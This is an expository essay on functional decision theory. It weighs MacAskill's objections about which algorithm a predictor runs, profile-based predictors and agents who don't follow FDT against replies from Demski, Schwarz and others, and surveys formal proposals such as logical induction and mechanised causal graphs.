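MacAskill thinks there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If the sign means "positive", it runs the same algorithm and writes the results differently. MacAskill argues that which algorithm it runs depends on how we interpret the display. If he is right, whether a predictor who simulates an agent runs her algorithm also depends on interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

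The calculators seem a weak example, because on either reading both displays would change if the sum were different. A predictor who simulates an agent and records one-boxing with a minus sign still makes a forecast that varies with the agent's output. FDT requires the forecast and the output to vary together, which they can do in different notations.

MacAskill's more general point is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be matched to the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in the matching, very many processes run very many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match the steps of an agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her output. That could alter the value of her options for reasons unrelated to her choice.

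Demski agrees that this is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account must exclude such matches. He replies that other views need such an account too, since anyone who thinks that whether an organism suffers depends on what it computes also needs there to be a fact about what it computes. He adds that Bayesians already accept that a problem's probabilities are partly subjective, and that counterlogicals might be subjective in the same way. This would let an agent with firm opinions apply FDT, but two FDT agents could then disagree about whether the same predictor's forecast depends on them without either making a mistake.

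### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also argues that a tiny change in how a prediction is made should not reverse the right choice. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the condition affects the box through a person, who looks for it and puts in the money if it will make the agent take one box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because someone is now making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that adding a person should matter so much, and he thinks that if the condition itself gradually became more like a predictor, FDT's recommendation would suddenly reverse at some point.

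FDT's defenders don't have to accept his description of the second case. The predictor who goes by eye colour is a person making a forecast, but FDT still recommends two-boxing against her, because if the agent's procedure doesn't influence the physical condition, it doesn't influence someone who only looks for that condition either.

Demski's answer to the gradual series is that every theory of expected value has sudden reversals. An agent who prefers an act worth 1 to one worth 0.999 may reverse her choice after a tiny change in the values. CDT's advice can also reverse after a slight change in the odds of a coin that determines which of two causal structures holds.

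The reversal is mild if the agent's confidence in the dependence changes gradually. Let w be her probability that the forecast depends on her output, and suppose that it always matches her output if it does. If it does not, the contents of box B are the same whatever she chooses. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

1,000,000w − 1,000

This amount changes smoothly and is zero when w is 0.001, so the agent is indifferent at the point where FDT's advice reverses. The formula answers the complaint about sudden jumps, but it assumes there is a fact for her to be uncertain about. If MacAskill is right that no fact settles which algorithm a process runs, it is unclear what w measures.

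### From an exact copy to an infallible book

The objections have different force against different predictors. Consider four who might fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem:

| How the predictor forecasts | Does the forecast depend on the agent's output? | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an exact copy of her procedure | Yes | Same function, same input |
| Uses a rough model of her reasoning | To some extent | The model's result would tend to change with hers |
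| Consults a statistical profile | Usually not | The profile would be the same whatever she decided |
| Reads an appointment book that is always right | Unclear | Reliability, or how the entries came about |

The exact copy fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence if it receives the same input as the agent. In Bomb, for example, it mattered whether the simulation saw a bomb.

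A rough model computes a slightly different function, so the definition does not strictly cover it. Extending the definition to such models requires more than matching answers. A program whose only instruction is "cooperate" gives the same answer as an agent who cooperates with her twin, but it would have cooperated whatever her procedure returned. Similarity must therefore concern how the model's answers would vary with hers, and FDT's proponents have no agreed way to measure this. In Newcomb's problem the measure need not be precise, because one-boxing is better as long as w is above one in a thousand. In Death on Olympus, climbing is better only if Death is fairly accurate, so a rough estimate might lead to the wrong choice.

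MacAskill thinks that most real predictors rely on something like a profile. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, might know what the agent did in the past, or might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. None of these methods involves the agent's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. MacAskill objects that this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

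Demski shares some of this concern and suspects that FDT recommends two-boxing more often than its defenders would like. But he doubts that one-boxing is right against very weak prediction methods, and he thinks a profile can sometimes depend on an agent's decision. Suppose a Scottish agent takes two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she considers having taken one box instead, perhaps she should imagine that the other readers did too. Whether this matters depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots if most of them take one box. If 45% now do, a shift of ten percentage points would lead the predictor to fill it, but if only 30% do, it would not.

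The agent's past choices are earlier outputs of her own procedure, and FDT has no rule for deciding whether they change when she supposes a different output today. Schwarz raised the same question about other problems.

Levinstein and Soares treat the appointment book as dependent on the agent's procedure because it is reliable. But reliability is not enough, since the predictor who goes by eye colour may also be right 99% of the time. They mention in a note that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Once she knows that her eyes are blue, she learns nothing more about box B from her choice, so she should not draw an arrow from her procedure to the forecast. She knows no fact that makes her choice similarly uninformative about what is written in the appointment book.

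But a correlation that remains after conditioning on everything the agent knows about herself is not always a dependence. In XOR Blackmail, her response to the letter is still evidence about termites, but according to FDT the termites do not depend on it. To tell whether the book's entries depend on her decision procedure, she therefore needs to know how they got there. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that they came from an accurate prediction of that procedure. If the entries had been right by pure luck, their accuracy would be a coincidence, like the two calculators both being pink, and she would have no reason to expect the next entry to be right.

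### Agents who do not follow FDT

In FDT's official formula, an agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume she is certain that she follows FDT. If she decides in some other way, FDT does not produce her choice, and a good forecast of her choice does not depend on what FDT outputs.

Levinstein and Soares have a more general formula in which the agent supposes that *her* algorithm, whatever it is, returned the act. They substitute FDT only because they are mainly interested in agents who follow it. This answers the objection to the formula, but it is less clear how the general version guides someone who chooses out of habit, since she would have to evaluate acts by supposing that her habit had produced something else. Many people may follow FDT only partially, like the people in the Murder Lesion model who sometimes act automatically,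 and FDT's advice would determine only some of their acts.

Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". Such agents are possible, so the supposition involves no counterlogical. It may be all she needs against a predictor who examined her, because if she had been the kind of person who takes one box, the examination would probably have revealed it, by ordinary causation. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles an earlier theory of this kind, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory.

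The simpler supposition gives a different result for twins with no shared history. If the agent had been the kind of person who cooperates, a double who developed independently on the other side of the universe would still have been the same as he actually is. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to treat his choice as depending on the same function as hers, as with the human and alien calculators. Cases like this are the strongest reason for FDT to use counterlogicals.

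### Attempts to state the dependence formally

Yudkowsky and Soares first try to define FDT with an operator that updates the agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical sentence were true. The agent could use it to ask, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define this operator, so they instead require a graph of the dependencies as an input.

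Logical induction, a method that researchers at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them and improves these probabilities over time. Demski thinks it largely answers the objection that nobody can have coherent probabilities for the output of a function, since an agent can be uncertain about a calculation even when its result follows from what she knows. But he reports that logical induction has so far produced only a conditional like EDT's, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not others. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, programs that use logical induction also face a version of the five-and-ten problem. According to *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, uncertainty probably does not help much, because an agent should not infer an option's value from having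 chosen it.

Demski also points to two simplified models. In modal updateless decision theory, a program uses the logic of provability to work out which acts are possible. It can then compare several acts even though it will perform only one. The other model represents a problem as a game tree with a single player, who picks the plan with the highest expected value at the start. This model needs no counterlogicals to give exact answers for transparent boxes and Bomb. It does not cover problems with several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

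*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds nodes to a causal graph for the mechanisms that determine the other variables, such as the policy behind a decision. EDT, CDT and FDT then become three different operations on a graph. The extra nodes also let us define updatelessness, the feature that leads FDT to leave the $1,000 even when the million is visible. The formula for CDT doesn't use them. These definitions make the difference between the theories precise once we have a graph, but a causal theorist and a functional theorist still draw different graphs for the twin prisoner's dilemma. Whoever draws the graph has to decide first whether the twins' policies are linked.

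A recent proposal makes no use of the agent's algorithm. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines EDT and CDT using structural equations, a standard tool for studying causes. He also proposes "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. He compares theories by what would happen if education or policy made a whole population follow one of them, and proves that his theory is best by this measure under certain assumptions. This gives an exact way to compare how much followers of each theory earn, but FDT's defenders would still need to show when two agents' outputs count as the same.

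### What causal decision theory has to explain

MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" because its advice is indeterminate until someone explains its counterfactuals. Demski replies that CDT is in much the same position, since it also takes the structure of a problem as given. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), for example, defines causal dependence by interventions, but always relative to a model of which mechanisms are at work, so a causal theorist needs a model before she can calculate anything.

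Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident that the two theories are equal in this respect. They call the lack of an account of counterlogicals FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They credit Judea Pearl with a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and say they know of no similar account for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a causal agent also imagines the impossible when she imagines acting differently while her decision function's output stays the same. When he considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function also returned "one-box". He thinks Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT do not involve impossible propositions in evaluating ordinary options. In a deterministic world, the causal theorist may still have to imagine a slightly different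 past or a small breach of the laws of nature, but neither contradicts mathematics.

Demski's deeper argument is that physics is mathematical, so counterfactuals about physical events are ultimately counterfactuals about mathematics. A commenter replies that we can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. We apply the same rules to the new state. That seems enough for most uses of CDT.

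Demski also doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Standard methods for finding causes do not account for uncertainty about mathematics, so he expects them to produce something like FDT's arrows by accident. EDT also has difficulty with an agent who can prove which act she will perform.

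The causal theorist's claims are still easier to test by experiment. She could test whether an act affects box B by having people switch their choices after the predictor has left, but nobody can change what a function returns for a given input. A functional theorist could instead send the predictor many agents who match in eye colour, nationality and upbringing but decide differently. If the forecasts followed their decisions, that would be good evidence that the predictor models how people decide. But this experiment compares different kinds of agents, so it tests the possible supposition that Schwarz recommends. It could not show whether the choice of an agent's unrelated double on the other side of the universe depends on the agent's own choice.
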